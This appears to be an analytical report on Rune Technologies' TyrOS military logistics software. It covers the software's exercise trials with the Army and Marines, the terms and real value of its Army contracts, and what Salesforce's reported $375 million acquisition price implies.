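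The faulty applications were probably not Rune's. The press reports on the memo do not name them, but the memo was written five months before Rune announced that it had joined the team. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* lists the partners at the time of the award as Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise, Microsoft, Palantir, Research Innovations and Striveworks. The applications could be Rune's only if the prototype also hosted software from companies outside that list.

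The criticism of the platform now matters to Rune because TyrOS runs on it. An intruder who got in through another company's application might be able to read a unit's stock levels and delivery routes. Without a log, investigators could not tell who had changed a figure or approved a plan. Joe Welch, the official in charge of modernising the Army's command systems, told Axios that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it. In recent testing, monitoring tools automatically quarantined one application that was behaving oddly. The Army has not named that application or published its review of TyrOS.

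### The 25th Infantry Division

A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, built another NGC2 prototype for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Rune joined this team in December 2025 and said it would install TyrOS at every level of the division. The division tests its prototype in exercises called Lightning Surge.

At Lightning Surge 2, in February 2026, soldiers fired real rockets and howitzers, so the ammunition stock figures should have fallen as they would in combat. Lockheed Martin (2026) says the system recorded ammunition levels automatically as the weapons fired and passed them to TyrOS. This could be an improvement on Scarlet Dragon, where a soldier had to type in the count at the gun, though Lockheed does not explain how the automatic recording worked. Lockheed claims the exercise demonstrated "improved logistics and sustainment forecasting", but it publishes no forecast, count of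 rounds fired or earlier figures for comparison.

The division used TyrOS for a different purpose at Lightning Surge 4. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* (2026) describes it as a tool for modelling fast-moving manoeuvres before troops try them in the field, and says this lowers cost and risk, but gives no figures for either. Such planning may be valuable, since a commander would want to know whether fuel can keep up with an advance, but it does not show that TyrOS can run a supply operation.

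Neither account mentions anyone deliberately cutting TyrOS off from the network. Both come from the company that leads the team and is paid for the prototype.

### Project Dynamis and the Philippines

Project Dynamis is the Marine Corps' effort to modernise its command systems. Its teams work in short rounds called serials, in which engineers change the software while Marines use it. Rune Technologies announced in May 2026 that TyrOS had become part of the project, after Serial 7. In the announcement, the project's director, Colonel Arlon Smith, said the serial had shown TyrOS to be "a game-changer".

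The release does not describe anything Smith saw that supports this judgement. It does not mention where the serial took place, how many Marines used TyrOS, what they planned with it or whether they lost communications. It also describes the setup of logistics tasks as "underway", so Smith may have been judging an unfinished product. His opinion has some value because he runs the project and does not work for Rune, but he has reason to want the project to look successful, and Rune chose the quotation.

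The project does take measurements. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, Serial 5 in March 2026, Marines cut the time needed to clear airspace for rockets by up to 80 percent. That figure is a best case, and the account gives no starting time in minutes, but no one has released even that much about logistics. Rune's chief executive says it is the only logistics company in the project, which would leave the Marines no rival product there to compare with Rune's.

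The same release describes what may be the most practical use of TyrOS so far. At Balikatan 26, an exercise in the Philippines, a joint task force used it to report food, water, fuel, personnel and other supplies for thousands of Marines, soldiers and sailors. The units were using real supplies, so mistakes in these reports could have had consequences. The reports were meant to show commanders what they had, and Rune does not claim that TyrOS forecast their needs or planned deliveries there. The release also gives no information on how long the reports took, how often they were wrong or whether the task force kept a second set of records.

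### How close it is to routine use

In a June 2026 release, Rune said it had deployed TyrOS across "operational formations" and listed the 25th and 4th Infantry Divisions, XVIII Airborne Corps and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory. The laboratory runs experiments, and the known uses at the other three were all exercises. People in those organisations have used the software, which seems to be what Rune means by "deployed", but that does not show that they depend on it.

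The Army is moving NGC2 as a whole beyond the prototype stage. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline, as Next Generation Command* (2026) describes the exercises with both divisions as "operational validations" and reports that ten months of feedback and data from them informed the choice of a common data system. It does not give the standards the prototypes had to meet. Ceder's *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that Rune was one of nine companies to receive initial one-year contracts in October to build applications for NGC2. At the time, the Army was delivering NGC2 to I Corps, which commands forces across the Indo-Pacific, where units can be thousands of miles apart.

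The Army's decision to keep paying Rune is indirect evidence that the software is useful. Officials had a year of exercises to find a serious fault and access to soldiers' complaints that outsiders have never seen. Rune also says that TyrOS was the only application that both the Anduril and the Lockheed teams selected. But customers may choose software that forecasts poorly if it is the best available or the easiest to connect.

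The 1st Cavalry Division in Texas may come closest to using TyrOS routinely. Under the 18-month contract announced in March, Rune is to install the software at several levels of the division to replace manual processes. Any weakness in it should become obvious if the supply staff give up their spreadsheets. If they keep using both, as some soldiers kept whiteboard maps in the Mojave, that would suggest they don't fully trust the software.

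### What a convincing test would measure

The natural baseline for ammunition forecasts is XVIII Airborne Corps' existing method, which assumes that everyone fires the full ration every day. If a battery with a ration of 100 rounds a day fires 20, 90 and 40 rounds over three days, the existing method predicts 100 each day and is wrong by 80, 10 and 60, an average of 50. A hypothetical model that predicts 30, 60 and 50 is wrong by 10, 30 and 10, an average of about 17, so its average error is two-thirds smaller.

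The average doesn't show whether the guns would run out of ammunition, though. If the battery started with no rounds and received exactly what the model predicted each morning, it would have ten rounds left after the first day but run out on the second, 20 rounds short. The old method wastes transport but never leaves the guns without ammunition. A useful test would therefore report underestimates separately from overestimates. No such figures are public for TyrOS, and Payne and Tan give no error rate for the old method either.

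Counting the shortages that the software prevents is harder, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. The Army could give two similar battalions the same mission, one with TyrOS and one with spreadsheets, and then have them switch methods. A single exercise would settle little, since luck could explain why the spreadsheet battalion ran out of something twice and the other once. Analysts could more easily run both methods on old records covering hundreds of days, but they couldn't learn from those how officers would have reacted to a warning. Neither Rune nor the services have published a count of shortages with or without the software.

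Planning time is easier to measure, but the measurement should run from when new orders or stock figures arrive until an officer approves a plan that the drivers can carry out. This includes the time staff spend checking and correcting the software's proposal. The only public statement about speed is Rune's claim for its Saga agent, which no published test supports.

To measure recovery after an outage, testers would cut the links for a fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, while units kept using supplies and booking trucks. They would then restore the links, time how long it took for every laptop to show the same figures, and check those figures against a physical count. They would also look for lost entries and for double bookings that the program had failed to flag. These further checks are needed because the laptops could all quickly show the same wrong number. Scott's remark about Ivy Sting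 4 is the nearest public evidence, but it doesn't include recovery times.

The last measure is how many errors the staff catch. Testers could plant 20 wrong stock counts and record how many the officers notice before they approve a plan. If officers caught 16 with spreadsheets but only 12 with TyrOS, the faster software would have made them less careful. The testers should also include some correct but surprising figures, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score. No such results are public.

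The 1st Cavalry Division could produce most of these figures if it records how its manual methods perform before replacing them. Its work with Rune should run until about September 2027, but Salesforce expects to complete the purchase by the end of January 2027. Salesforce will therefore have to rely on whatever unpublished results Rune and its military customers have shared with it.

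## What the Army contracts commit the government to buy

The Army awarded Rune a $2 million contract in February 2026 and another with a stated value of $99 million in June. The government has committed the full $2 million, but nobody has published how much of the $99 million it has promised to spend. The two are different types of contract, and announcements rarely make the difference clear.

### How to read a contract announcement

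The Department of War, as the current administration calls the Defense Department, publishes a daily list of its new contracts worth $7.5 million or more. In a simple purchase, the large dollar figure near the start of each entry is the price. For example, the department's *Contracts for June 16, 2026* (2026), which includes Rune's contract, also lists a $9,299,836 Navy purchase of 308 magnetometers for submarines. The Navy obligated the full amount at the time of award, meaning that it legally committed the money to that purchase.

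The government often uses an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract when it expects to need something repeatedly but doesn't know how much. The contract sets the terms in advance, and government offices then place orders for specific purchases. The dollar figure in the announcement is the contract ceiling, the most that all orders combined can cost. Offices can place orders only during the ordering period. An option lets the government extend that period, but the company can't require it to.

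Federal purchasing rules require an IDIQ contract to guarantee the company a more than nominal amount of business, but in practice this minimum can be very small. In January 2026 the Air Force announced 23 awards for contract labour with a shared ceiling of $7.01 billion, according to the copy of that day's list in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. It obligated $11,500 in total, or $500 per award, which is probably the guaranteed minimum.

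An order's announced value can also exceed what the government has committed to spend. Suppose a brigade orders a year of software for $1 million, with options for two more years at the same annual price. The supplier might announce a $3 million order, but the government has obligated at most $1 million, and the brigade can let the options lapse. Federal contracts also normally allow the government to terminate "for convenience", even during the first year. It then pays for the work done and some of the supplier's costs of stopping.

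### Rune's $99 million contract

The Pentagon's entry describes "a $99,000,000 firm-fixed-price contract" for TyrOS, which sounds like a purchase for $99 million. "Firm-fixed-price" only means that the price of each order will not change with Rune's costs. The entry goes on to say that the Army will determine funding with each order, and that it expects the work to finish by 15 June 2031. It never uses the term IDIQ, but the contract number, W9128Z-26-D-A002, contains the letter D, which the government uses for indefinite-delivery contracts. (A stand-alone contract has a C in that position, and an order has an F.)

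HigherGov's *Rune Technologies Inc. Enterprise Contract* (2026), a copy of the Army's award notice on a website that compiles federal contract data, describes the agreement as an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract with a maximum value of $99 million and a five-year ordering period that began on 16 June 2026. It is a single-award contract, so only Rune can receive orders under it. The notice doesn't give the guaranteed minimum or any amount obligated at the start.

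Other entries on the same day's list include more financial detail. MDB Group, which provides analysts and programme support, won a contract with a total face value of $101.8 million, slightly more than Rune's. Its entry also lists an initial action worth $13.6 million and $10 million obligated by the Army, which shows roughly how much work MDB has to start with. There is no equivalent figure for Rune's $99 million contract, and on the public record the $9.3 million magnetometer contract is a firmer commitment.

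Rune would receive $19.8 million a year if the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling at an even rate, but orders are unlikely to be even, and the government has no obligation to spend close to that much. The contract is meant to make buying easier. Rune Technologies says that any authorised part of the Department of War can order TyrOS and related services without running a new competition, which cuts the process from months to days. The Army has made similar arrangements with other suppliers. In March 2026, it announced an enterprise contract with Anduril to replace more than 120 separate procurement actions for that company's commercial products (U.S. Army, 2026).

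This could help Rune a great deal, because a young company that must negotiate a separate contract with every interested division may spend more on paperwork than it earns from a small first sale. But each division still needs money in its own budget and has to choose TyrOS over other purchases. Many separate offices will make that choice, some after a single exercise with the software.

The ceiling may not reflect expected demand. Several federal approval rules have long applied to awards above $100 million, which gives officials a reason to stay just below that amount. Salesforce's previous Army contract had a ceiling of $99.7 million, and Anduril's 2025 award for the NGC2 prototype was worth $99.6 million. The Anduril award was a separate agreement with a team that Rune had not yet joined, and its size does not indicate what Rune will be paid.

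No order under Rune's contract had become public by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that none exist. The Army said in its notice that it will post later orders only by exception, and the Pentagon's entries in the federal contracts database normally become public after about 90 days, so orders from the autumn may not be visible yet. Rune was also one of nine companies that received one-year contracts in October to build applications for NGC2. The Army could have placed Rune's as an order under the June contract, but this is not clear from published accounts.

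### The $2 million PORTAL award

PORTAL (Predict, Optimize, Recommend, and Track for Adaptive Logistics) is an Army programme for supply software that works when communications are poor. It pays for Rune's work with the 1st Cavalry Division. HigherGov's *W5170126CA041* (2026), named after the contract number, gives the contract's value as $1,999,032 and shows that the Army has obligated all of it. The fixed-price contract runs from 23 February 2026 to 23 August 2027. HigherGov estimates that it supports an average of six full-time staff.

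The money comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), through which federal agencies pay small companies to develop technology the agencies might later buy. Phase I normally tests whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II pays for development. The Army let Rune go directly to Phase II, which Rune says recognises that its technology had already proved feasible. That is a fair reading, but feasibility was easy to show because soldiers had already used the software in exercises. Officials also made the decision before the 1st Cavalry Division began its work under the contract, so it does not reflect the results of that work.

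PORTAL may matter more for the purchases that could follow it. In Phase III, an agency can, without holding another competition, buy products that grew out of the research. A successful test in Texas would give the Army a second way to buy TyrOS, in addition to the $99 million contract, and would give other divisions a reason to order it. Neither is automatic, and the $2 million contract does not commit the Army to further purchases.

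### What the single bid shows

According to the Pentagon's entry for the $99 million contract, the Army solicited bids over the internet and received one. The evidence doesn't establish that Rune has no competitors or that the Army tailored the contract to the company, though a single bid could suggest either.

The contract is for TyrOS by name, which a rival with better forecasting software could not have offered. The number of bids therefore does not show how many companies make something similar. A competition to supply "software that forecasts a division's fuel and ammunition use for five years" would have tested the market better.

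According to its award notice, the Army ran the competition through the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a Pentagon catalogue of technology. Companies submit short video pitches, officials assess each one against published criteria, and those that pass go into the catalogue. A buyer can then negotiate with one company without holding another competition, because the assessment has already met the legal requirement for one. If the Army found Rune in the catalogue and asked it for a proposal, it would have received only one bid. The notice does not record whether officials looked at other logistics products first.

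The Pentagon uses the same wording loosely elsewhere. Two property appraisers won $25 million contracts from the same Army office in Texas on the same day as Rune, with consecutive contract numbers. The Pentagon listed one bid for each, though at least two firms evidently wanted that kind of work. It also reported that the Army solicited bids over the internet for Salesforce's January contract and received one. But in its notice of that award, included in HigherGov's *Salesforce Software Licenses and Services*, the Army called it a sole-source award and wrote that the requirement "is available from only one source".

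HigherGov records 115 bids for PORTAL, but the solicitation it names was a broad Pentagon announcement covering small-business research. The count may therefore include proposals on many unrelated subjects, and it doesn't show that Rune beat 114 other logistics companies.

Because only one company bid, the Army had no competing price when it made the award. Officials must still judge whether a price is reasonable, but they have to use other evidence, such as what Rune charges its other customers. Later orders will also lack competing prices, because no other company is on the contract. That gives Rune more bargaining power on price as long as units want TyrOS specifically. The contract doesn't prevent units from buying another product under a different contract.

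The Army could buy other products. Sacra, whose profile of Rune is written for investors and gives few sources, considers DEFCON AI the most direct threat to the company. DEFCON AI makes software that models and simulates the movement of forces under attack, and Sacra says that Air Mobility Command, which runs the Air Force's transport aircraft, already uses it. According to Sacra, DEFCON AI has a broader scope, covering air, sea and rail, while Rune concentrates on the ground. A headquarters moving a brigade across the Pacific might choose between the two, but a supply officer working from a laptop at the front probably wouldn't.

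Adyton looks closer to Rune at that end of the market. According to Sacra, its software compiles reports that soldiers file by phone into an overview of a unit's supplies, works offline, and has won pilots with Special Operations Command and Marine Corps units. Marines in the Pacific are also trying Tagup's product, and Govini connected its software to the same ammunition data as Rune's at Scarlet Dragon. Sacra also counts Lockheed Martin as a rival because it sells spare-parts forecasting with its aircraft, although Lockheed chose TyrOS for its NGC2 team. No published comparison shows which of these products could replace TyrOS, but a buyer who wanted an alternative would have several companies to consider.

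### Salesforce's $5.6 billion contract

Salesforce's agreement with the Army works in the same way on a much larger scale. The Pentagon's January entry gives "the amount of this action" as $5,644,302,996, which is the ceiling of an IDIQ, not an amount the government already owes. Salesforce expects the contract to affect its finances only as offices place orders.

The agreement has a five-year base ordering period and an option for five more years. Its ceiling averages about $560 million a year over ten years, but the government would spend that much only if it took up the option and ordered the full amount. The contract began on 26 January 2026 and the last date for orders is 26 June 2035, which leaves nine years and five months for ordering. The ten years seem to count from 27 June 2025, when the Army awarded the contract that this one replaced.

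Bloomberg Government's *Billion-Dollar IT Work Flows From Resellers Back to Tech Firms* (2026) reports that the change raised the ceiling from $99.7 million to $5.6 billion. The U.S. Army's *FAR Part 6 Justification and Approval* (2026), its legal case for the award, explains that only the Army could use the old contract, while the whole department can use the new one. The document attributes the new ceiling to expected growth over ten years across that larger group of customers. The Army blacked out its estimates in the published version, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at the figure.

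Some of the orders will also replace business that Salesforce already had. The justification covers renewals of existing subscriptions and maintenance, as well as advice and other services. Many military offices used to buy Salesforce's products through resellers such as Carahsoft, and Bloomberg Government expects the new contract to leave resellers with less work. When an office moves a subscription from a reseller to this contract, the full price appears as a new order, but Salesforce gains only a direct customer and perhaps the reseller's margin.

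The largest order on record is from the Air Force. Salesforce describes it as a $72 million licence agreement covering the Air Force and the Space Force. HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009-FA701426F0060* lists a one-year order worth up to $98.5 million, of which the Air Force has obligated $74.1 million. Salesforce and HigherGov may be counting different things, such as the licences alone and the licences plus optional extras, but neither explains the difference.

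HigherGov also lists smaller Army orders, including one worth up to $22.7 million for recruiting software, one of $9.1 million for human resources, one of $7.0 million for Project ARIA, an initiative of the Army's chief of staff, and one of $5.4 million for the Corps of Engineers. *W519TC26DA009-W519TC26FA212* gives a sixth order's potential value as $4.4 million over five and a half years, but the Army has obligated only $0.8 million.

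These six orders, from the contract's first few months, could be worth about $147 million in total, or 2.6 percent of the ceiling. HigherGov's *W519TC26DA009* (2026), a summary of the whole contract last modified on 27 February, gives a lower total and appears to leave out the orders from March onwards. Its text gives $105.9 million as the amount obligated, but its table lists that figure as the value of current awards and puts the amount obligated at $81.5 million. The table is more likely to be right, because the Air Force order makes up most of the total and that order's record shows only $74.1 million obligated.

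Salesforce quickly received orders under its contract. But to average $560 million a year, the Pentagon would have to place the equivalent of nearly six Air Force orders every year until 2035. Some large customers may still be waiting for their subscriptions to expire before they switch, so orders in the first months are a poor guide to the later rate.

Salesforce may be limited in selling TyrOS under its own, much larger contract. That contract covers "Salesforce products", and the company might argue that TyrOS becomes one when the purchase closes. But according to the Army's justification, new licences and services outside the original agreement will still need a separate justification from the office placing the order if the government has not previously competed them. Rune could argue that the Tradewinds competition meets this condition, but a contracting officer would have to agree.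 Ordering TyrOS under Rune's contract would be simpler until June 2031.

### What happens to Rune's contracts under a new owner

The government approves the transfer of a federal contract to another company by signing a novation agreement with the old and new contractors. The new contractor takes on the obligations, and the old one normally guarantees the new contractor's performance. The government may refuse the transfer if it thinks the change is against its interests, and the original company then remains responsible for the work.

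The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, does not require a novation if Salesforce buys Rune's shares and Rune keeps its staff and equipment and continues to do the work, because the contracting party has not changed. The same usually applies if a temporary Salesforce subsidiary merges into Rune and Rune survives, a common way to buy a start-up with many shareholders. If Rune instead merged into a Salesforce company and ceased to exist, the parties would probably need to ask the Army to recognise that company as Rune's successor. The government began a broad rewrite of the regulation in 2025, so the exact wording that applies depends on the clauses in Rune's contracts, which are not public.

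The companies haven't disclosed which structure they chose. Resilience Media reported that Salesforce is paying Rune's investors in cash and shares, but it could do so whether it is buying Rune's shares or its assets.

Salesforce sells to the Army through Computable Insights and might eventually want to move Rune's engineers and contracts into that subsidiary. Moving the contracts would require the government's approval, even if the original purchase did not. Companies usually request this approval, called a novation, after the transfer, and it can take months. In the meantime, the old contractor often stays in place and hires the new one as a subcontractor. Salesforce can avoid this process by keeping Rune as a separate legal entity until the contracts end.

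If the Army dislikes the new owner, it can stop placing orders once it has met the guaranteed minimum, even without a formal right to approve the sale. It might do so, for example, if the engineers who supported a division left, or if Salesforce raised prices where the contract allows it.

Under separate rules, a company that handles classified information at its own premises needs a facility clearance. It is not public whether Rune has one. If it does, it must report the change of ownership and any new senior managers, and update its declaration of foreign interests, which covers matters such as foreign shareholders, debts and income. Salesforce is an American company, but it is publicly listed and has customers and investors around the world, so the declaration would take more work than it did when Rune was a start-up with a few venture funds behind it. Salesforce would also have to hold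 a clearance at least as high as Rune's or formally exclude itself from Rune's classified information. It has almost certainly dealt with these rules before, because Computable Insights works for intelligence agencies.

Rune will lose its status as a small business. The Pentagon's list marks it as one with an asterisk, but the size limits count a parent company's revenue along with its subsidiary's, and Salesforce's revenue was $11.6 billion in its latest quarter. Rune has to report its new status within 30 days of the purchase closing. For new awards, it may have stopped counting as small on 29 October, because the Small Business Administration generally treats a signed merger agreement as a completed merger when it works out a company's size.

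Losing small-business status should not block orders under the $99 million contract. HigherGov lists no small-business restriction on it, though this is weak evidence because the same page leaves the industry code blank in one place and gives it in another. Even if there is a restriction, the rules would probably allow the orders. Since January 2026, they have barred companies that outgrow the size limits through an acquisition from certain later orders reserved for small businesses, mainly under contracts shared by several suppliers. Under a single-company contract like Rune's, offices can generally keep ordering, but they can no longer count the spending towards their target for buying from small businesses. A contracting officer short of it at the end of the year would therefore have slightly less reason to choose TyrOS.

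PORTAL was open only to small businesses, but eligibility is tested at the time of award, so Rune should be able to finish the work. Once Salesforce owns it, Rune won't be able to win new Phase I or Phase II contracts, which have been a common way for start-ups to get the military to pay for early development. Salesforce can easily afford to replace a $2 million award, but Rune would lose the close contact with a test unit that came with it. Phase III has no limit on company size, so the Army could still buy the results of the PORTAL work from Rune.

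## What the reported price says about Rune's value

The largest sum the government is publicly known to have committed to Rune is $2 million, about half a percent of the $375 million Salesforce is reportedly paying. Salesforce must therefore be paying mainly for sales that are not public or have not happened yet.

### Where the $375 million figure comes from

The figure comes only from two unnamed sources whom Resilience Media cited the day after the announcement. Two days later, Dina repeated it in The Next Web but noted that the outlet had not verified it. Other reports that quote the figure from Resilience Media add no evidence. Two sources are better than one, but both could be relying on the same document, or both could be on the seller's side, where people often prefer a high figure.

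No known company filing gave the price as of early December 2026. The first that might is Salesforce's quarterly report for the three months to 31 October, because the company announced the agreement two days before that period ended. The SEC received the previous year's report for the same quarter on the evening of 3 December, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2025) listing. If this year's report omits the price, the annual report next spring may omit it too, since companies often combine small purchases into one line.

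Even if the reported total is right, the deal's value to Rune's owners could depend on Salesforce's share price. Resilience Media reported that the price was a mix of cash and shares but did not give the split. Salesforce's shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading on 2 December, according to Wheatley. If half the price were a fixed number of shares, a 10 percent fall would cut the package from $375 million to about $356 million. If the agreement promised shares worth a fixed dollar amount, Rune's owners would lose nothing, because Salesforce would hand over more shares.

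Buyers of start-ups also commonly set aside money for employees who stay for several years, and promise the sellers more if the business meets targets. Nobody has reported whether the $375 million includes either kind of payment. If it included, for example, $50 million for employees who stay and $50 million that depends on future sales, Rune's shareholders would be sure of only $275 million, and Salesforce would be paying partly for work that employees had yet to do. If those payments were in addition to the $375 million, Salesforce could spend $475 million.

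### Rune's funding and last valuation

In February 2025, Rune announced that it had raised $6.2 million in its seed round, the first substantial money a start-up takes from investors (Rune Technologies, 2025). Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Point72 Ventures and XYZ Venture Capital took part. In July 2025 the company raised another $24 million in its Series A, the next stage of funding. Human Capital led that round, joined by the earlier backers and two other new investors, Pax VC and Washington Harbour Partners, according to Rune Technologies.

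The two rounds add up to $30.2 million, which matches the total of about $30 million that Metinko and Resilience Media report. In-Q-Tel's investment, which Rune announced in September 2025, was therefore probably small or not included in that total.

Gokul Subramanian, Anduril's senior vice president for software, invested personally in Rune's seed round. Anduril later chose TyrOS for its NGC2 team. No public evidence suggests that his investment influenced that choice, but it makes Anduril's support less independent than it looks. Lockheed Martin's decision to use TyrOS is better evidence of outside demand, since Lockheed has no known stake in Rune.

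Rune's last valuation was $134 million, but according to Dina, only one of Resilience Media's two sources gave this figure. *Rune Technologies*, a page by Premier Alts, a broker of private companies' shares, gives $127 million as of 21 July 2025 without explaining its method. This is weak support, but the two numbers are close enough to suggest that the $134 million dates from the Series A. At that time TyrOS had not taken part in Scarlet Dragon, and Rune had not joined either NGC2 team or won its two Army contracts, so some increase in its value since then is unsurprising.

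### Why the price ratios are not investors' returns

The reported price is 2.8 times the last valuation and about 12.5 times the capital Rune had raised. Neither figure is an investor's return. The price covers the whole company, including the founders' and staff's shares, most of which they received for their work rather than for investing part of the $30 million.

A hypothetical split shows the difference. Assume that the $134 million valuation included the new money, so the Series A investors got 17.9 percent of Rune for their $24 million. Assume also that the seed investors had bought 20 percent for $6.2 million, which the Series A diluted to 16.4 percent. If the full $375 million went to shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the results would be:

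| Investors | Invested | Received | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | $6.2 million | $61.6 million | 9.9 |
| Series A | $24 million | $67.2 million | 2.8 |
| Both rounds | $30.2 million | $128.7 million | 4.3 |

In this example nobody earns 12.5 times their money, and the investors together earn about a third of that multiple. The Series A investors earn 2.8 times their money, but only because the example leaves out everything that usually reduces the payout. New shares issued after July 2025, to In-Q-Tel or to new employees, would shrink their stake, and any part of the price that Salesforce reserved for staff would reduce the amount left for shareholders. If Salesforce reserved $50 million, the Series A multiple would fall to 2.4.

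### What Rune would have to earn

Investors usually judge a software company's price against its annual revenue, but Rune has not published that figure. If it is $10 million, Salesforce is paying 37.5 times revenue, which would be very high even for a fast-growing software company. If it is $25 million, the multiple is 15, which would be easier to defend if sales were growing quickly.

The known contracts give only a rough idea of which is closer. The PORTAL award averages about $1.3 million a year, and the ceiling of the June contract averages $19.8 million a year. Rune also has income from the NGC2 teams, the Marine Corps and its October contract, but nobody has published the amounts. To reach $25 million, Rune would need heavy use of the June contract or substantial undisclosed business.

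Two companies with $10 million of revenue could also be worth very different amounts, depending on the kind of revenue. A brigade that renews a software licence every year costs little to serve after the first year. A brigade that pays Rune's engineers to connect TyrOS to its databases may bring in as much money, but Rune has to pay the engineers, and the income stops when they finish.

To earn 10 percent a year on the reported price, Salesforce would need $37.5 million of annual operating profit. Its operating margin was 22.8 percent in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua. At that margin, Rune would need about $164 million in annual revenue, more than eight times the average annual ceiling of its June contract. Rune would not need to reach that revenue immediately, but the longer it takes, the more revenue it would eventually need. Profit on other Salesforce products that the armed forces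 buy because of TyrOS would also count, and this may be a large part of what Salesforce expects.

Salesforce could instead have tried to build its own version. Assuming each engineer costs $300,000 a year, $375 million would pay 250 engineers for five years, which should be enough to write a program like TyrOS. But they would start without Rune's contract, its links to Army systems or its year of exercises with soldiers. If the Army chooses its logistics software in the next year or two, a program finished in 2030 would be too late, even if it were better. The price therefore makes more sense as payment for time and access than for the code alone.

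### The 80 percent growth claim

Salesforce says its defence business is growing 80 percent a year. That would make it easier to believe that TyrOS can find many more buyers, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how large the business is. It could have grown from $50 million to $90 million, which would be about 0.2 percent of Salesforce's forecast revenue, or from $500 million to $900 million, which would be almost 2 percent.

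Salesforce's military orders suggest that the business is not tiny. The Air Force alone has obligated $74.1 million under the contract that Salesforce won in January. One order of that size would also be enough to make a $93 million business grow by 80 percent, which is a reason for caution, because a business that depends on a few large orders can grow very fast one year and hardly at all the next. The business could still be the larger size, because public records may omit classified work and older contracts.

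Reuters also does not specify whether the 80 percent growth Salesforce claimed was in revenue, new orders or the annual value of its subscriptions. New orders can jump when a customer signs for several years at once, even though the revenue arrives gradually. Some of the increase could also come from offices that used to buy through resellers and now buy directly. Dollar figures for revenue in two consecutive years would answer most of these questions, but Salesforce has not published them.

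### How Rune compares with other purchases

Rune is much smaller than the other companies Salesforce has recently bought or agreed to buy. The table compares their reported prices with $46.3 billion, the middle of Salesforce's revenue forecast for the fiscal year.

| Company | Product | Reported price | Share of forecast revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informatica | Data management | $8 billion | 17% |
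| Braze | Marketing software | $5.66 billion | 12% |
| Fin | Customer service AI | $3.6 billion | 8% |
| Cresta | Customer service AI | $2.7 billion | 6% |
| Rune | Military logistics | $375 million | 0.8% |

The prices are not strictly comparable. Braze's price is its enterprise value, which adjusts for cash and debt, according to secwatch.observer's *Salesforce to acquire Braze for $5.66B enterprise value, $47.50 cash per share* (2026), an automated summary of Salesforce's filing. Informatica's price excludes its debt. Resilience Media does not say which kind of figure it reports for Rune, but the difference is probably small for a young company that has raised only $30 million.

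Informatica is the clearest comparison because Salesforce reports its revenue. Informatica contributed $470 million in the latest quarter, or about $1.9 billion at an annual rate, so Salesforce paid a little over four times annual revenue (somewhat more with the debt). At the same multiple, Rune would need about $88 million of annual revenue to be worth $375 million, and it is very unlikely to have that much. But Informatica was a mature company, and buyers pay more for each dollar of revenue when they expect it to grow quickly. If Rune had $10 million of annual revenue now and doubled it every year, it would pass $88 million in a little over three years.

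Rune's business is also more concentrated than Fin's or Braze's. Fin had more than 30,000 customers when Salesforce announced that purchase, and secwatch.observer reports about 2,770 for Braze. Either could lose its largest customer and stay in business. Nearly all of Rune's known business comes from the US military, directly or through contractors such as Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Individual divisions can make their own choices, but a change in the Army's plans for NGC2 could affect most of them at once.

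### Whether acquisitions answer investors' fears about AI

Salesforce charges many customers per seat, meaning for each employee who uses its software. If AI does more of the work, customers may employ fewer people and buy fewer seats. They might also use AI to write simple business software themselves.

Fin is an example of how an acquisition could help Salesforce. The company says its AI resolves an average of 76 percent of customer queries without human help. A business that used it might cut its support staff from 100 to 40, and Salesforce could lose the income from 60 seats. If Salesforce owns the AI, it can charge for the queries the AI resolves and recover some or all of that income. Buying Fin also gives Salesforce a finished product sooner than it could develop one, along with the team that built it.

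Customers seem to want Salesforce's AI. Annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) from Agentforce, its software for building AI agents, reached $1.2 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, up 205 percent from a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) puts the combined figure for Agentforce and Data 360, which brings together a company's customer data, at about $3.9 billion. That is roughly 8 percent of Salesforce's forecast revenue. In September, Saha and Panda argued in *Salesforce postQ* (2026) that AI products and stronger bookings would help speed up growth in the second half of the year.

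The results of 2 December partly supported this. Revenue grew 13 percent, compared with 10.8 percent in the previous quarter, and both revenue and adjusted earnings beat analysts' estimates. Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026) reports that contracted revenue for the next 12 months rose 14 percent to $33.6 billion. That growth is hard to reconcile with a collapse in demand. Benioff told analysts that seats were "durable" and that customers were signing longer contracts.

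But acquisitions supplied much of the growth. Salesforce did not yet own Informatica in the same quarter of 2025, and without Informatica's revenue, growth would have been roughly 8.5 percent. Salesforce forecasts growth of 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter, when both years' figures will include Informatica for most of the quarter. Earlier in the year, Salesforce raised its full-year forecast by $300 million before currency effects, and $200 million of that came from two pending purchases, Fin and the content management company Contentful. Revenue from acquired companies doesn't show that customers want more of Salesforce's older software.

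Earnings per share are similarly flattering. They rose 13 percent even though net income fell 2.5 percent, because a $25 billion share buyback left Salesforce with far fewer shares. The buyback cost 67 times the reported price of Rune.

Investors reacted mainly to the forecast. Salesforce expects fourth-quarter revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion, below the $12.34 billion analysts had expected. It attributed about $50 million of lost revenue to exchange rates, which would explain less than half of the gap between the midpoint of its forecast and the analysts' figure. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment in equipment, was $1.47 billion against an expected $1.94 billion. The fall in the shares shows that a year of acquisitions had not settled investors' doubts, though we can't tell from one evening's trading how much of it came from fear of AI and how much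 from disappointment with the forecast.

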